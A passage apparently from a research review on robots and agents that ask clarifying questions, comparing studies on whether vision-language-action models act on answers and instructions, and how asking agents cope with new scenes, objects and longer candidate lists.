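The people in this check typed their answers while looking at the target picture, so the result is good evidence that a VLM can replace a careful person who can see the object. A user at home often has to answer from memory, and may not know whether there is a lamp beside the chair she wants. People also took between 4 and 15 seconds to answer, compared with about 2 for a VLM, so tests with a simulated user can underestimate how long a conversation would take.

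### Whether the answer changes the action

A correct answer to a clarifying question is useless if the robot would have made the same movement without it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* comes close to testing this. It kept the scene the same, gave vision-language-action models an instruction that named the wrong object, and recorded how often the robot still completed the original task. The instruction no longer asked for that task, so a high success rate in the last column is a bad sign.

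| Model and type of task | Correct instruction | No instruction | Wrong object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, scene suggests the task | 100% | 60% | 60–90% |
| X-VLA, goal left open | 94% | 10% | 4–10% |
| GR00T N1.5, scene suggests the task | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5, goal left open | 97% | 0% | 0% |

When the scene suggested the task, both models often did what they had been trained to do in that scene, whatever object the instruction named. A robot running such a model might ask which object a person wants, be told "the milk" and pick up the soup. When the scene left the goal open, the models rarely carried out the original task if the instruction named a different object. That is better, but it shows only that the instruction affected the movement. The robot may have picked up the named object or failed to do anything useful.

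When the researchers told another model, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%). A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activations which type of instruction they had received, with over 99% accuracy. The models therefore encoded the type of instruction, but this information often had little effect on what the arm did.

*Ask-to-Clarify* gives some evidence that its robot uses the answers, since the robot could hardly have done so well on the fruit tasks without them, but it had been trained on those tasks.

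### New objects, new scenes and more candidates

It is unclear whether agents that ask clarifying questions handle unfamiliar conditions better than agents that don't. A clean test would train two versions of the same agent equally, one that asks and one that doesn't, then compare how much each version's performance drops from familiar to unfamiliar conditions. None of the studies in the table did all of this.

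Ramrakhya and colleagues came closest. They gave the same training to an agent that asked questions and one that didn't, then tested both in new scenes, first without changing the type of task and then on new tasks that required more questions. For example, the training tasks might have two objects of different colours, while the new ones had three or four. On the new tasks, the asking agent's success rate fell by more percentage points than the silent agent's (25 compared with 11), but by a smaller proportion (27% compared with 34%).

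Neither figure is very informative. The silent agent did no better than chance in either test, so its performance could hardly get worse. There are also no results for familiar scenes, so the experiment can't show how much worse either agent did in a new home.

Extra candidates don't always cause such a large drop. GPT-4o lost only 1.5 points on the new tasks when it had worked examples and a full list of the objects in the home. The small trained agent may have lost more because it had to find the objects with a camera, but the two models differ in many other ways.

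In Zorzi and colleagues' navigation tests, the agents that asked questions seem more robust to new kinds of object. Light-CoNav kept 79% of its success rate on familiar kinds, and AIUTA kept 75%. Among the agents that did not ask, PSL kept 52% and OVON 32%, while the success rate of SenseAct-NN, which learned to navigate by reinforcement learning, fell from 6.6% to 0.2%.

The questions may have little to do with this. AIUTA and Light-CoNav explore with VLFM, which was not specialised for the familiar objects, whereas OVON and SenseAct-NN were trained to navigate to particular kinds of object and so should do worse when the objects change. Adding questions to OVON, or removing them from AIUTA, would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of this training.

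The text-only shopping episodes provide the clearest evidence about the number of candidates, since harder requests there generally have longer lists. The table shows how often Khebour and Krishnaswamy's agents chose the right object.

| Questions the request needs | Never asks | Trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40.4% | 99.6% |
| Two | 20.1% | 95.1% |
| Three or more | 14.6% | 72.9% |

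The trained agent kept a large lead at every level. Its drop in the last row is less serious than it looks, because three questions can't single out the referent in 15 of those 48 episodes. With a camera and a real person, though, a longer list would also mean more chances to overlook or misdescribe an object, and each extra question would give the person another chance to make a mistake.
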